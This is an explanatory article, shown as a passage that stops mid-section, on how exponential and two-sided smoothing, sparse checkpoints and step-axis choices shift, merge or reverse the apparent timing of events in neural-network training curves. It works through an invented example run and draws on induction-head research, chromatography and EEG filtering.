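# How smoothing, checkpoint spacing and logarithmic step axes make events in training plots look simultaneous

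## How a training plot is made and what "at the same time" means in it

A neural network learns through small corrections to its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Each correction is a training step, and a run may last thousands or hundreds of thousands of steps. Researchers follow a run by plotting quantities against the step number. The most common is the loss, which measures how badly the network predicts its data and falls as training goes on. Other curves show test scores or measurements of parts inside the network. When two curves appear to bend at the same place, people naturally suppose that the two changes are connected. Many current beliefs about how language models acquire their abilities rest partly on such inferences.

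However, "the same place" refers to a position on a plot, and measurements from the run go through several processing stages before they are plotted. Each stage can shift an event or make its timing less precise. An apparent alignment is a pair of events that look simultaneous in a plot, whether or not they were simultaneous in training.

### From the run to the page

Researchers measure the values in a training plot either during the run or afterwards. The training program computes the loss at every step anyway, so it can log the value during the run, usually at a fixed interval such as every 10 steps. Many other quantities take too much computation to measure during the run, so the researcher saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at particular steps, and computes the quantities from those afterwards.

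If a change took place between two saved checkpoints, nobody can date it more precisely than that interval, because the weights from in between no longer exist. The only remedy is to train again. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes such a case. The public checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models, were too sparse between steps 1,000 and 10,000 to follow a transition of interest, so the researchers trained a small model from scratch and saved it often. The new run used the same data in a different order and on different hardware, so strictly speaking it dates an event in the training of another model.

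Researchers often leave further gaps in the record by measuring only some of the available checkpoints. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 27 checkpoints for Pythia. They fall at doubling steps up to 512, then at 1,000 and 3,000, and then every 10,000 steps from 13,000 to 143,000, so the spacing grows from one step to 10,000. Plotting software may also drop points from a logged curve before drawing it, though these can be recovered as long as the full log survives.

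Next, most people smooth the curve by plotting a running average instead of the raw values, because training loss jitters from one batch of data to the next. The most common choice, the exponential moving average, flattens events and also makes them appear later. Last, the person making the plot chooses a linear or logarithmic step axis. This choice removes no data, but it determines how much width each stretch of training gets, and therefore whether a reader can see two events as separate.

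The unit on that axis also matters when a plot compares several runs. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) fits a formula for the step at which induction heads, a mechanism in language models, appear. The step number falls with batch size B as B^−0.37, while the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) read by then rises as B^0.63. Making the batch four times larger therefore makes the event earlier by a factor of about 1.7 in steps but later by a factor of about 2.4 in tokens, so which of two such runs gets there first depends on the unit. Within one run at constant batch size, converting steps to tokens only relabels the axis, and events that line up in one unit also line up in the other.

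A single published curve can pass through most of these stages. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) use random sampling to estimate a quantity called the local learning coefficient at checkpoints. They smooth the resulting curve lightly and differentiate it with respect to the logarithm of training time before dating any events. The dates therefore depend on the checkpoint spacing, sampling noise, smoothing and time scale as well as on the network.

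### Why coincidence counts as evidence: induction heads

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a science of AI has to ask why a model developed a behaviour, which means studying training as a process in time. Timing can rule out explanations with little effort, because a mechanism that produces a behaviour should not appear after it. Timing can also narrow a search. In *How a model got its weights*, Trott describes looking for internal components whose development tracked a model's growing ability to tell apart the senses of ambiguous words. He adds that the match did not establish what the components did, which he and a colleague then tested by disabling them.

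The best-known argument that relies on events happening at the same time in training comes from Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They studied transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Transformers contain attention heads, which draw information from earlier tokens when the model predicts the next one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it, so having seen A followed by B, it predicts B when A appears again. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, which they defined as a model predicting better the further it has read. They measured this as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th.

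They reported four changes in the same window of training, roughly from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens:

- The in-context learning score improved sharply, from a difference of less than 0.15 nats (a unit of loss) to about 0.4, where it stayed.
- Induction heads formed.
- The loss curve showed a small bump, a stretch of visibly steeper improvement.
- The path traced by the model's losses on individual tokens, reduced to two dimensions, turned abruptly.

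One-layer models, in which induction heads cannot form, showed none of this.

How closely these curves could be compared depended on how often the team saved snapshots of the models. For each small model (one to six layers, 10,000 steps, about 10 billion tokens), the team saved 200 snapshots, one every 50 steps, or about every 50 million tokens. The whole transition, which the team called the phase change, appeared in these models at about 1 to 3 billion tokens, so about 40 snapshots fall inside it. The six full-scale models, from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, had only 15 snapshots each, or 14 for the largest. These were saved at doubling steps from step 32 to step 131,072, plus one or two final saves.

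Step 2,048 corresponds to 2.15 billion tokens. In four of the six models, the next two snapshots fall at 4.3 billion and 8.6 billion tokens, so the window from 2.5 to 5 billion contains only one. The snapshots are even further apart in the two largest models, whose steps held more tokens from that point on. If both curves are low at 2.15 billion tokens and high at 4.3 billion, the changes look simultaneous even though they could be 2 billion tokens apart. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged the problem and called co-occurrence over 15 points in time "less surprising and weaker evidence".

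The window appears as a coloured band on many plots, and its position comes from the derivative of the in-context learning score. One curve therefore sets the band, and the reader checks whether the others change within it. This is reasonable, but the band is 2.5 billion tokens wide, so changes inside it could still happen one after another. Later writers also disagree about where the window lies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) repeats the figure of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, while Aoyama and colleagues cite the same work for 1 to 3 billion.

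The original argument also relied on the number of models. Olsson and colleagues reasoned that two sharp transitions were very unlikely to coincide by chance in so many of them. But they had one run per model, and all models trained on a given dataset saw the same examples in the same order, so these were not independent trials. (Some small models trained on a different dataset did show the same transition.) The team also pointed out that models might at this moment learn the more general skill of combining layers, which would produce induction heads and other sources of in-context learning at the same time, and better time resolution would not settle whether this is what happens.

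For this reason they went beyond observation and altered the architecture so that each attention head could mix the previous token's key (the vector a head matches its search against) into the current one. This lets a single layer perform induction. In-context learning then developed in one-layer models, where it had been absent, and arrived earlier in two-layer models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats this change to how the ability forms as stronger causal evidence than disabling a head in a finished model, which only shows what that model relies on at that point.

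Later work has supported the link in some settings and narrowed it in others. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, still called the timing an "interesting coincidence" whose dynamics were little understood. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) attributes the drop in loss to the induction head in a small synthetic model whose behaviour reduces to 19 quantities. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared 12 models and found that learning a task from a few examples in the prompt depends mainly on a different type of head, though many heads of that type start as induction heads during training. The difference between early-token and late-token loss depended more on induction heads in all but the smaller models. So the 2022 coincidence may be real for the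 score that Olsson and colleagues plotted, but it may mislead readers who take that score as a measure of learning from examples in the prompt.

### One curve, several dates

Even a complete record does not determine when something happened. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* compares an induction score with a measure of how training examples influence one another. In the text, the score begins to rise "right before" the other curve, but in the figure caption it rises "together" with it. Both descriptions may be accurate if the first refers to the start of each rise and the second to the whole rise. To compare when two curves change, a researcher has to choose a feature of each curve and a rule for locating it.

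An invented run makes the difference measurable, because its true event times are known. It lasts 50,000 steps. Curve A, logged every 10 steps, is flat except for a Gaussian bump of height 1 centred on step 8,000 with a standard deviation of 200:

A(t) = exp(−(t − 8,000)² / (2 × 200²))

Curve B is 0 before step 8,300 and 1 from that step on. The true gap, from the peak of A to the jump in B, is 300 steps.

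Papers report when several kinds of event happen in training. A peak is a curve's highest point. Trott recounts a 2024 study by Tyler Chang and colleagues in which language models' predictions were most similar to plain word frequencies at around step 1,000, and then peaked in similarity to the statistics of two-, three-, four- and five-word sequences, in that order. A threshold crossing is where a curve passes a fixed level, and a steepest point is where it changes fastest. A plateau is a stretch where the slope is close to zero. Hoogland and colleagues place their stage boundaries at plateaus.

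An onset, the beginning of a change, is the hardest of the five to pin down. Aoyama and colleagues fit a chain of straight segments to the curve and take the first joint. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, look for the point of greatest acceleration. They choose a distance Δ and find the step t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)],

that is, the rise over the next Δ steps minus the rise over the last Δ.

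Applied to curve A, with no noise and no smoothing, the rules give these dates:

| Event in curve A | Rule | Step | Steps until the jump in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | rises through 10% of its height | 7,571 | 729 |
| Onset | greatest acceleration, very small Δ | 7,654 | 646 |
| Threshold crossing | rises through half its height | 7,765 | 535 |
| Steepest point | greatest upward slope | 7,800 | 500 |
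| Peak | highest value | 8,000 | 300 |
| Threshold crossing | falls through a third of its height | 8,296 | 4 |
| Plateau | returns to within 1% of the baseline | 8,607 | −307 |

The dates for a single bump span more than 1,000 steps, over three times the gap between the two curves. Almost none of that spread comes from curve B, because its jump happens within one step and so begins, crosses every threshold and levels off at almost the same time.

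The onset given by the acceleration rule also depends on Δ, which the table doesn't show. The onset of A moves to step 7,624 when Δ is 200 and to step 7,000 when Δ is 1,000. At step 7,000 the curve has not reached a hundred-thousandth of its height, and the rule picks that step only because it is 1,000 steps before the peak. Sparse checkpoints encourage analysts to use a large Δ, or to fill in missing values from neighbouring checkpoints, as Chen and colleagues do. They used the rule to argue that BERT, an early language model, first develops attention heads that follow grammatical relations and then, within the same steep drop in loss, starts to judge difficult grammar correctly. The choice of Δ would matter a great deal if the order of the two onsets were their only evidence, but they also suppressed these heads during training, and the later ability did not emerge.

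A plotted quantity can have its own threshold, which the plot doesn't show. In the models of Aoyama and colleagues, four measures of induction changed abruptly at around the same time, but accuracy rose slightly later than the rest. Accuracy counts a prediction only when the right token ranks first, so a model that moves the right token from rank 50,257 to rank 2 still scores zero.

### Three errors

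On a linear plot 1,000 pixels wide, the 300 steps between A and B occupy 6 pixels, so the reader has little visual evidence of the gap. Three kinds of error are possible.

The gap can vanish, so that A and B appear to change together, and a reader may conclude that they share a cause or that both curves measure one underlying event. The gap can also grow, and a reader who sees 700 steps between the two may suppose there is a slow intermediate process, or dismiss a connection that exists. Finally, the order can reverse, so that B appears to change before A. This is the most damaging error for a causal argument, because it can lead the reader to reject the true explanation and accept its opposite.

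The table already contains an example of each. The gap is 4 steps if we date A by when it falls through a third of its height, and 729 if we date it by when it first reaches a tenth of its height. If we date A by its return to the baseline, B comes first by 307 steps. Mismatched rules can therefore change the gap, or even the order, without any processing of the data. If we always date A by its peak and B by its jump, any departure from 300 steps must come from how the curves were recorded, thinned, smoothed or drawn.

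## How exponential smoothing moves and flattens events

Smoothing alone can erase the 300 steps between the peak of A and the jump in B, and it can also more than double them. The exponential moving average (EMA) takes in one reading at a time:

s_n = β s_{n−1} + (1 − β) x_n

Here x_n is the nth logged reading, s_n is the smoothed value plotted in its place, and β, the smoothing weight, is a number between 0 and 1. Repeatedly substituting the formula into itself shows that the reading from k points ago has weight (1 − β)β^k (Somefun, 2025, *Momentum is not an EMA*). At β = 0.99, the latest reading has a weight of 1%, and the reading from 100 points ago still has a weight of 0.37%.

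All of this weight lies on the present and the past, so the smoothed value describes the curve as it was some time ago. Two numbers measure how long ago. The first is the average age of the readings, weighted by how much they count:

mean lag = Σ k(1 − β)β^k = β/(1 − β) points

At β = 0.99 this is 99 points. The second is the time constant τ, the number of points over which the weights shrink by a factor of e (about 2.72):

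τ = −1/ln β points

At β = 0.99 the time constant τ is 99.5 points. The two are nearly equal whenever β is close to 1. The time constant is useful because it links the EMA to a large body of engineering work. In *Ten Little Algorithms, Part 2*, a tutorial for programmers of small devices, Sachs (2015) derives the same average from a differential equation whose only parameter is τ.

Both numbers count logged points, so they have to be multiplied by the logging interval to convert them to steps. In the example run, which logs every 10 steps, a mean lag of 99 points is 990 steps. It would be 99 steps if the program logged every step, and 9,900 if it logged every 100. Two curves smoothed with the same β therefore lag by different amounts if their logging intervals differ, which often happens when a plot shows training loss beside a test score that takes longer to compute. Giving both curves about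 the same lag in steps requires a different β for each. A β of 0.99 at 10-step logging corresponds to 0.99^10, or about 0.904, at 100-step logging.

### The start of the series

The recursion needs a value to start from, and a bad choice creates an event of its own. Suppose the loss stays at 4 throughout and the average starts from zero. At β = 0.99 the first smoothed value is 0.04, and after 100 readings it has climbed only to 2.5, so the plot shows a long rise in a curve that never moved. The weights given to actual readings add up to only 1 − β^n after n readings, and the rest of the weight still sits on the artificial zero. Dividing by that sum repairs the error:

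corrected s_n = s_n / (1 − β^n)

The sample code in *Smooth line plots*, a help page from the experiment-tracking service Weights & Biases, makes this correction. Some programs start from the first reading instead. That avoids the false rise from zero, but the first reading still has 37% of the weight after 100 readings, which matters for a loss that starts high and falls fast.

The correction removes the pull towards zero but not the lag. The lag is smaller near the start because the average covers fewer past readings. After 100 readings, at about step 1,000, the corrected average lags a steady trend by about 410 steps, and the lag then grows towards 990 steps. By step 8,000 the weights add up to 0.9997, so neither the correction nor the starting value visibly affects A and B.

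### The lag depends on the event

Smoothing delays a curve by a constant 990 steps only where the slope is steady, so an analyst can't undo the smoothing by sliding the whole curve back. On a straight ramp, each reading differs from the last by the same amount, so averaging readings with a mean age of 990 steps gives exactly the value the ramp had 990 steps earlier. The science-education publisher JoVE explains in its lesson on such systems that the output of any filter of this type eventually follows a ramp at a constant distance set by the time constant.

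If the curve instead jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the smoothed value after m readings at the new level is 1 − β^m. At β = 0.99, it passes one half on the 69th reading. The first of these readings is at the jump itself, so the crossing comes 68 intervals, or 680 steps, after the event. The continuous formula, τ ln 2, gives 690. The smoothed curve covers about 63% of the distance after one time constant and takes 2,980 steps to cover 95%.

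The beginning of the jump does not move at all. Each new reading adds (1 − β)β^k to the smoothed curve, and that amount is largest at the first reading after the change. The smoothed jump is therefore steepest exactly where the raw one is, at step 8,300, and flattens from there. For the two curves of the example run, smoothed at β = 0.99, the rules give these dates:

| Event | Raw step | Smoothed step | Lag in steps |
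|---|---|---|---|
| B starts to rise; B rises fastest | 8,300 | 8,300 | 0 |
| B reaches half its height | 8,300 | 8,980 | 680 |
| B reaches 95% of its height | 8,300 | 11,280 | 2,980 |
| A rises through 10% of its own height | 7,571 | about 7,710 | about 140 |
| A peaks | 8,000 | 8,290 | 290 |
| A falls back below 0.01 | 8,607 | about 11,920 | about 3,310 |

A single smoothing setting produces lags from zero to more than 3,000 steps. The last row is the most misleading for dating the start of a plateau, because A is flat again soon after step 8,600 while the smoothed version keeps falling for thousands of steps. Sachs calls the effect a frequency-dependent delay. Slow changes lag by nearly the full 990 steps and fast ones by less, so the smoothed curve has a different shape from the raw one, and shifting it by a fixed number of steps can't recover the original.

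### Why the peak moves by 290 steps

The equation in Sachs shows where the new peak has to be. For a raw curve x(t) and its smoothed version y(t),

τ dy/dt = x − y

The smoothed curve rises while the raw curve is above it and falls while the raw curve is below it, so it turns where the two cross. The top of a smoothed bump therefore lies on the falling side of the raw bump, at the height the raw curve has dropped to by then.

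To find the crossing for curve A, take a Gaussian bump of height 1 centred on μ with standard deviation σ. Averaging it with exponential weights gives

y(t) = (σ/τ) √(2π) exp(σ²/(2τ²) − (t − μ)/τ) Φ((t − μ)/σ − σ/τ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a bell curve that lies to the left of a given point. Now set y(t) equal to the raw bump, exp(−(t − μ)²/(2σ²)), and write w for the argument of Φ. The exponentials combine into a single square, and what remains is

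Φ(w)/φ(w) = τ/σ, with the peak at t = μ + σ²/τ + σw

where φ is the height of the normal curve at w. The position of the peak depends only on the bump's width and the time constant.

In the example run, σ is 200 steps and τ is 995 steps, so τ/σ is 4.975 and w is 1.261. The shift is 200²/995 + 200 × 1.261 = 40 + 252 = 292 steps. This formula treats time as continuous. In the logged run, the newest reading has age zero, which reduces the shift by about half a logging interval, to 287 steps. The nearest logged point is step 8,290. The raw bump has fallen to 34% of its peak height there, so the smoothed peak is also 34% of that height.

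The same reasoning explains why 290 is so much smaller than 990. However heavy the smoothing, the crossing must happen while the raw bump is still falling, which ends by about step 8,600. When τ is much shorter than the bump, the peak moves by about τ. When τ is much longer, the peak stays on the falling side of the bump and gets lower instead, so the delay of a brief event depends mostly on its width. For a lasting change, such as a ramp or a jump, the delay keeps growing in proportion to τ.

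### The same distortion in chromatography

Chromatographers have worked with this shape for decades. Their instruments separate a mixture and record each substance as a peak when it reaches the detector. They identify a substance by when its peak arrives and measure its quantity by the peak's area, so a filter that moves and widens peaks is a practical problem. Older detectors often filtered the signal with a resistor and a capacitor. EmbeddedRelated's *First-Order Systems* gives the equation for that circuit, which is the one above with τ replaced by the product of resistance and capacitance.

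A Gaussian averaged with exponential weights is called an exponentially modified Gaussian. According to Golubev (2017), in *Exponentially Modified Peak Functions in Biomedical Sciences and Related Disciplines*, chromatographers have used it since the mid-1960s, and psychologists separately adopted it at about the same time to describe how long people take to respond to a stimulus. The algebra is easy to get wrong, and Golubev cites a survey that found only 12 of 18 different-looking formulas for the function in chromatography essentially correct. In 1991, *Review of the Exponentially Modified Gaussian (EMG) Function Since 1983* reported that the function was increasingly accepted as a good model of real peaks.

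*The mobility of packaged phage genome controls ejection dynamics*, a study of viruses that uses this function to separate overlapping peaks in heat measurements, gives its mean, which moves later by τ, and its variance, which grows from σ² to σ² + τ². Smoothed curve A therefore has a standard deviation of about 1,015 steps, up from 200. Its long right tail puts its centre of mass at about step 8,990, although its peak is at 8,290. An EMA of logged points only approximates this function, because its weights fall in steps of one logging interval, but at β = 0.99 the approximation is very close.

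Smoothing does not change the area under the peak, because the weights add up to 1. *Myths and Facts* (2024), written by chemists at the University of Texas at Arlington for the instrument maker JASCO, makes this point about detector smoothing in general but adds that the original shape is lost. The chemists ran one 30-second separation at several smoothing settings with everything else unchanged. The first peak's plate count, a standard measure of peak sharpness, fell from 3,900 on the "Fast" setting to 2,800 on the slowest. Someone who did not know about the setting could have attributed the drop to the column.

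Chromatographers also try to separate the instrument's effect from the process under study, and the same habit would suit training curves. *Lévy Formulation of the Stochastic Theory of Chromatography* treats the width and tail that the instrument adds to a peak as parameters of the measuring system, separate from what happens in the column. *Influences of detector time constant variations on efficiency calculations* recommends that laboratories quote column efficiencies at zero time constant, so that results from different detectors are comparable. The equivalent for a training curve is to take event dates from the raw log. Smoothing in training plots can also be far heavier than a chromatographer would accept. Hinshaw, writing for practitioners in *LCGC North America*, suggests that a time constant of twice the peak's standard deviation might already count as excessive tailing. For curve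 A at β = 0.99, the ratio is five.

### What happens to the gap between A and B

People often smooth only the noisier of two curves. If that curve is A, smoothing moves its peak to step 8,290 while B still jumps at step 8,300, so the gap shrinks from 300 steps to 10, a single logging interval. On any ordinary plot the two events look simultaneous. With slightly heavier smoothing, at β = 0.995, A's peak appears at about step 8,350, after B's jump.

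Smoothing both curves equally preserves the gap between A and B only by coincidence. The next table gives the time of A as its peak and the time of B as the point where it reaches half its height.

| β | Peak of A | Height of A | Half height of B | Gap if only A is smoothed | Gap if both are smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no smoothing | 8,000 | 100% | 8,300 | 300 | 300 |
| 0.9 | 8,080 | 92% | 8,360 | 220 | 280 |
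| 0.95 | 8,130 | 79% | 8,430 | 170 | 300 |
| 0.98 | 8,220 | 53% | 8,640 | 80 | 420 |
| 0.99 | 8,290 | 34% | 8,980 | 10 | 690 |

At β = 0.95, smoothing delays A and B equally, so the gap between them is correct. The gap shrinks slightly at lower β and grows quickly at higher β, because B's delay is proportional to the time constant and A's is not. An analyst who tried only 0.9 and 0.95 could reasonably but wrongly conclude that smoothing doesn't affect the gap.

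Even the figure of 690 depends on the dating rule. Smoothed A turns down at step 8,290 and smoothed B starts to rise at step 8,300, so a reader who looks at where the curves bend will see what looks like a transfer from one process to another. On these same smoothed curves, B is 10 steps from the peak of A if dated by its steepest rise and 690 steps away if dated by half height, and neither number is the true gap.

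Smoothing can also separate events of the same kind or reverse their order if their widths differ, even when they are dated by the same rule. Suppose two bumps both peak at step 8,000, one with a standard deviation of 200 steps and the other with 1,000. After smoothing at β = 0.99, the narrow one peaks at 8,290 and the wide one at 8,690, 400 steps apart. If the narrow bump had really peaked 300 steps after the wide one, its smoothed peak would be at 8,590, which is 100 steps before the wide one's. This matters for training data because the events being compared often have very different widths. For example, when a brief disturbance in the loss is compared with a gradual improvement on a test, smoothing makes the improvement look later than it was relative to the disturbance.

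### Two bumps become one

Broadening can also make two events look like one. If A has a second bump at step 8,600, equal in height and width to the first, the raw curve has two clear peaks with a dip between them to about 65% of their height. After smoothing at β = 0.99, the curve has one peak, at step 8,810.

The dip disappears because, by the crossing rule, a smoothed curve falls only when the raw curve is below it. The raw curve drops to about 0.65 halfway between the two bumps, but the smoothed curve has only reached about 0.38 by then, so it keeps rising through the dip. It turns down only after the second bump, so its peak doesn't line up with either raw peak. Raw bumps of this width show separate peaks when they are more than 400 steps apart. After this smoothing, they need to be about 750 steps apart, and just beyond that distance the dip is so shallow that a little noise would hide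 it.

Hinshaw calculated how much tailing increases the overlap between chromatography peaks, using a much milder tail in which τ equals σ. He compared pairs of peaks at a resolution of 1.5, where resolution is the distance between two peaks divided by their average width at the base. At that resolution, about 0.14% of a symmetrical peak's area spills into its neighbour. The overlap was 7.6 times as large for tailing peaks, even though they were further apart. He advised chemists to start with a resolution of at least 2, to leave room for tails that develop later. Nobody can choose how far apart a network's events will be, so the only available adjustment for training curves is to smooth less.

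A merged peak is a particular risk when checking whether two curves changed together. An event near step 8,800 in a third curve would appear to coincide with a single large change in A, although A changed twice, with peaks at steps 8,000 and 8,600.

### Why people use it anyway

W&B says smoothing is for seeing trends in noisy data, and an EMA does this well. It multiplies the standard deviation of independent noise by √((1 − β)/(1 + β)), which is about one fourteenth at β = 0.99. (Sachs uses the rougher rule √(1 − β), which gives one tenth.) If the noise in A's readings has a standard deviation of 0.5, the raw bump is only twice as high as the typical noise and hard to see. Smoothing removes two thirds of the bump's height, but the smoothed bump is almost ten times as high as the remaining noise.

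The method also needs little computation. Sachs writes it as a single line of code, and the program has to store only the last smoothed value. It uses no future readings, so it can run during training, and a point already drawn never changes. For someone watching a run to see whether it is going well, these advantages matter, and a lag of hundreds of steps does little harm.

However, more smoothing does not always make an event clearer. At β = 0.95, the bump in A keeps 79% of its height, so it also stands nearly ten times higher than the remaining noise, and its peak moves by 130 steps instead of 290. Once the time constant is about as long as the event is wide, heavier smoothing reduces the signal about as fast as the noise, and the delay keeps growing.

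Redding argues in *Uniform Smoothing Is Better Than Exponential Smoothing* that training plots should use a plain average over a fixed number of readings instead of an exponential moving average (EMA). An EMA always makes a falling loss look higher than it is, and the error is worst early in training, when the loss moves fastest. Redding sees no reason to favour the last few readings, since a model barely improves from one batch to the next, and thinks the memory savings that once justified the EMA no longer matter. With a uniform window, readers also know exactly which points went into each value, and plotting programs can add error bars in the usual way.

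The EMA also has a usable sample size. For independent noise, an EMA with β = 0.99 reduces noise as much as a plain average of 199 readings, so its error bars are no harder to compute. A uniform window that looks only backward also lags, and Redding acknowledges that it remains biased. The average age of the readings in a 199-reading window is 99 points, exactly the mean lag of the EMA, so the two are equally late on a steady ramp.

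The EMA and the backward window differ when the curve bends. For example, a loss might decay exponentially towards its final level with a time constant of 2,000 steps. Several thousand steps into the run, the EMA at β = 0.99 shows the remaining excess at about 2 times its true value, and the backward window of 199 readings shows it at about 1.7 times. The EMA is further off because it still gives a little weight to very old readings, when the loss was much higher. Redding's criticism is therefore right for the early part of a loss curve, though the difference is moderate.

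The uniform window's more important advantage is that it can preserve the gap between two events. Its weights are symmetric around a point 990 steps back, so it delays the peak of a symmetric bump and the half height of a jump by the same amount. In the example run, the peak of A moves to 8,990 and the half height of B to 9,290, so they are still 300 steps apart. Moving both curves back by 990 steps would restore the original dates, but each smoothed value would then depend on later readings, as in any centred window. No single shift restores both dates for the EMA, because its weights are asymmetric.

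In practice, noise would remove much of this advantage for A. The window is so much longer than the bump that the smoothed curve has a flat top at 25% of the original height, and it stays within 1% of its maximum from about step 8,470 to about step 9,510. The peak is at step 8,990 in noise-free readings, but any realistic amount of noise could move it almost anywhere in that range, before or after the smoothed jump in B.

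## Two-sided smoothing, false early signs and correlation created by smoothing

A centred moving average replaces each reading with the mean of the readings within a fixed distance on both sides. This removes the lag, but a change at step 8,300 alters the smoothed curve before step 8,300.

In the example run, a centred window of 199 readings keeps the middle of A's bump and the halfway point of B's jump at their true steps. But B's smoothed curve now climbs in a straight line from step 7,310 to step 9,290, although its raw curve is flat before and after the jump.

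A Gaussian kernel also averages over both sides but gives nearby readings more weight:

smoothed x(t) = Σ x_i exp(−(t_i − t)²/(2h²)) / Σ exp(−(t_i − t)²/(2h²))

Here x_i is the reading at step t_i, and h is the kernel's standard deviation, or bandwidth, which sets how wide a range of steps the average covers. W&B offers both methods and recommends the Gaussian one for unevenly spaced points, where a fixed-width window can give misleading results.

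A Gaussian-process fit, which Hoogland and colleagues use for their LLC curves, is a third two-sided method. The analyst assumes how closely the curve's values at two steps should resemble each other, given the distance between them, and calculates the most plausible curve from the noisy readings:

fitted x(t) = k(t)ᵀ (K + vI)⁻¹ x

Here x is the vector of readings, K is the matrix of assumed covariances between logged steps, k(t) is the vector of assumed covariances between step t and the logged steps, v is the noise variance, and I is the identity matrix. Once the analyst has fixed K, k(t) and v, every fitted value is a weighted sum of readings from both sides, as with a kernel. Some weights can be negative, so the fitted curve may dip slightly before a jump. The method also gives an error band, but the band is reliable only if the assumed smoothness is right, and a sudden jump violates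 the usual assumptions.

### What stays in place

A symmetric kernel doesn't move the peak of a symmetric bump, because it gives equal weight to matching points on either side of the peak. With h = 500, the peak of A stays at step 8,000, though its height falls to 37%. This kernel reduces independent noise to about one thirteenth, almost as much as an EMA with β = 0.99, which moved the same peak by 290 steps. The two-sided method is clearly better for dating a single clean peak.

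The peak has to be isolated, though. Suppose A's bump sits on a curve that falls steadily by one bump height every 10,000 steps. The slope moves the raw peak 4 steps earlier and the smoothed peak about 79, because smoothing makes the bump lower and wider, and the same slope shifts a flatter peak further.

Smoothing can also merge neighbouring events. The previous section gave A a second, equal bump at step 8,600. A Gaussian kernel with h = 500 merges A's two bumps into a single peak at step 8,300. The smoothed plot would then show A peaking exactly where B jumps, although the unsmoothed A has no peak at that step.

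### How B starts to rise before A peaks

After smoothing, B's jump becomes an S-shaped rise that follows the cumulative normal distribution, Φ((t − 8,300)/h). The curve still reaches half its height at step 8,300, but it reaches 10% of its height 1.28 bandwidths earlier, at about step 7,660 when h = 500. When A peaks at step 8,000, smoothed B has already completed more than a quarter of its rise.

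| Bandwidth h in steps | Peak of A | Height of A | B reaches 10% | B's 10% point relative to A's peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no smoothing | 8,000 | 100% | 8,300 | 300 after |
| 100 | 8,000 | 89% | 8,170 | 170 after |
| 200 | 8,000 | 71% | 8,040 | 40 after |
| 300 | 8,000 | 55% | 7,920 | 80 before |
| 500 | 8,000 | 37% | 7,660 | 340 before |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 20% | 7,020 | 980 before |

The order reverses at a bandwidth of about 230 steps, which is less than the true gap. Smoothing doesn't move the peak of A, so an analyst who checks the peak could wrongly conclude that smoothing hasn't moved anything else.

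This matters most for claims that an internal measure rises before a behaviour does, which are attractive partly because an early internal signal could warn of a coming ability. Internal measures are often noisy, so researchers have a reason to smooth them and leave a cleaner test score unsmoothed. If both curves jump at step 8,300 and only the internal one is smoothed, using a kernel with h = 500, the smoothed curve will reach 10% of its height 640 steps before the behaviour changes.

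Smoothing both curves with the same kernel removes this false lead only if the two changes are equally sharp. Suppose the behaviour improves along a cumulative normal curve with a standard deviation of 1,000 steps. Because this rise is already wide, the kernel moves its 10% point only about 150 steps earlier. If a sudden internal change coincides with that 10% point in the raw data, it will appear to come about 490 steps earlier after smoothing.

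The same problem occurs in EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp. *Detection of Near-Threshold Sounds is Independent of EEG Phase* examines whether people are more likely to hear a faint sound when it begins at a certain point, or phase, in a slow brain wave. Two-sided filters made the chance of detection seem to vary between 40% and 60% with the phase at that moment, because they spread the brain's response to the sound back into the time before it. That response differed between sounds people heard and those they missed, so the measured phase partly reflected whether the person had heard the sound.

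*Auditory Brainstem Responses to Continuous Natural Speech in Human Listeners* describes a similar risk in locating brain activity. People use symmetric filters because they keep peaks at the right time, but these filters could let activity in the cortex at 25 milliseconds alter the curve at 6 milliseconds, when only the brainstem should be responding. When the goal is to locate activity, the paper recommends one-sided filters, applied sparingly because they delay peaks.

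The size of the error depends heavily on the filter. In *Filter Effects and Filter Artifacts in the Analysis of Electrophysiological Data*, Widmann and Schröger (2012) replied to a review by VanRullen that advised against any filtering when the timing of a response matters. In VanRullen's simulation, filtering smeared the onset over tens or even hundreds of milliseconds. Widmann and Schröger attributed most of this to a badly designed filter and reduced the error to about 4 to 12 milliseconds with better ones, but they agreed that smoothing makes onsets look too early. Whether this error matters for a training curve depends on how wide the kernel is compared with the claimed lead.

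### A kernel of 20, but 20 what?

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) give enough detail to make that comparison in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained small transformers to infer a linear rule from examples and predict the next value. Each model saw a fixed number of different rules during training. It could memorise them or learn ridge regression, a general method that also works on new rules. Models trained on an intermediate number of rules first approached ridge regression and later specialised in the rules they were trained on, so their loss on new rules fell and then rose. They call the step where this loss is lowest the critical time.

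They also used principal component analysis to reduce each model's predictions to a few curves. The second curve roughly tracks the difference between the general and memorising solutions.

They smoothed the loss and component curves with a Gaussian kernel of standard deviation 20 to make similar curves easier to tell apart and to estimate the critical times reliably. An appendix shows the raw and smoothed curves side by side, which is good practice, but doesn't give the unit of the standard deviation.

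The unit is almost certainly checkpoints. In another comparison, Carroll and colleagues use only the checkpoints saved every 100 steps and smooth with a standard deviation of 3. If that meant 3 steps, the smoothing would have almost no effect, because the nearest checkpoint would be 33 standard deviations away.

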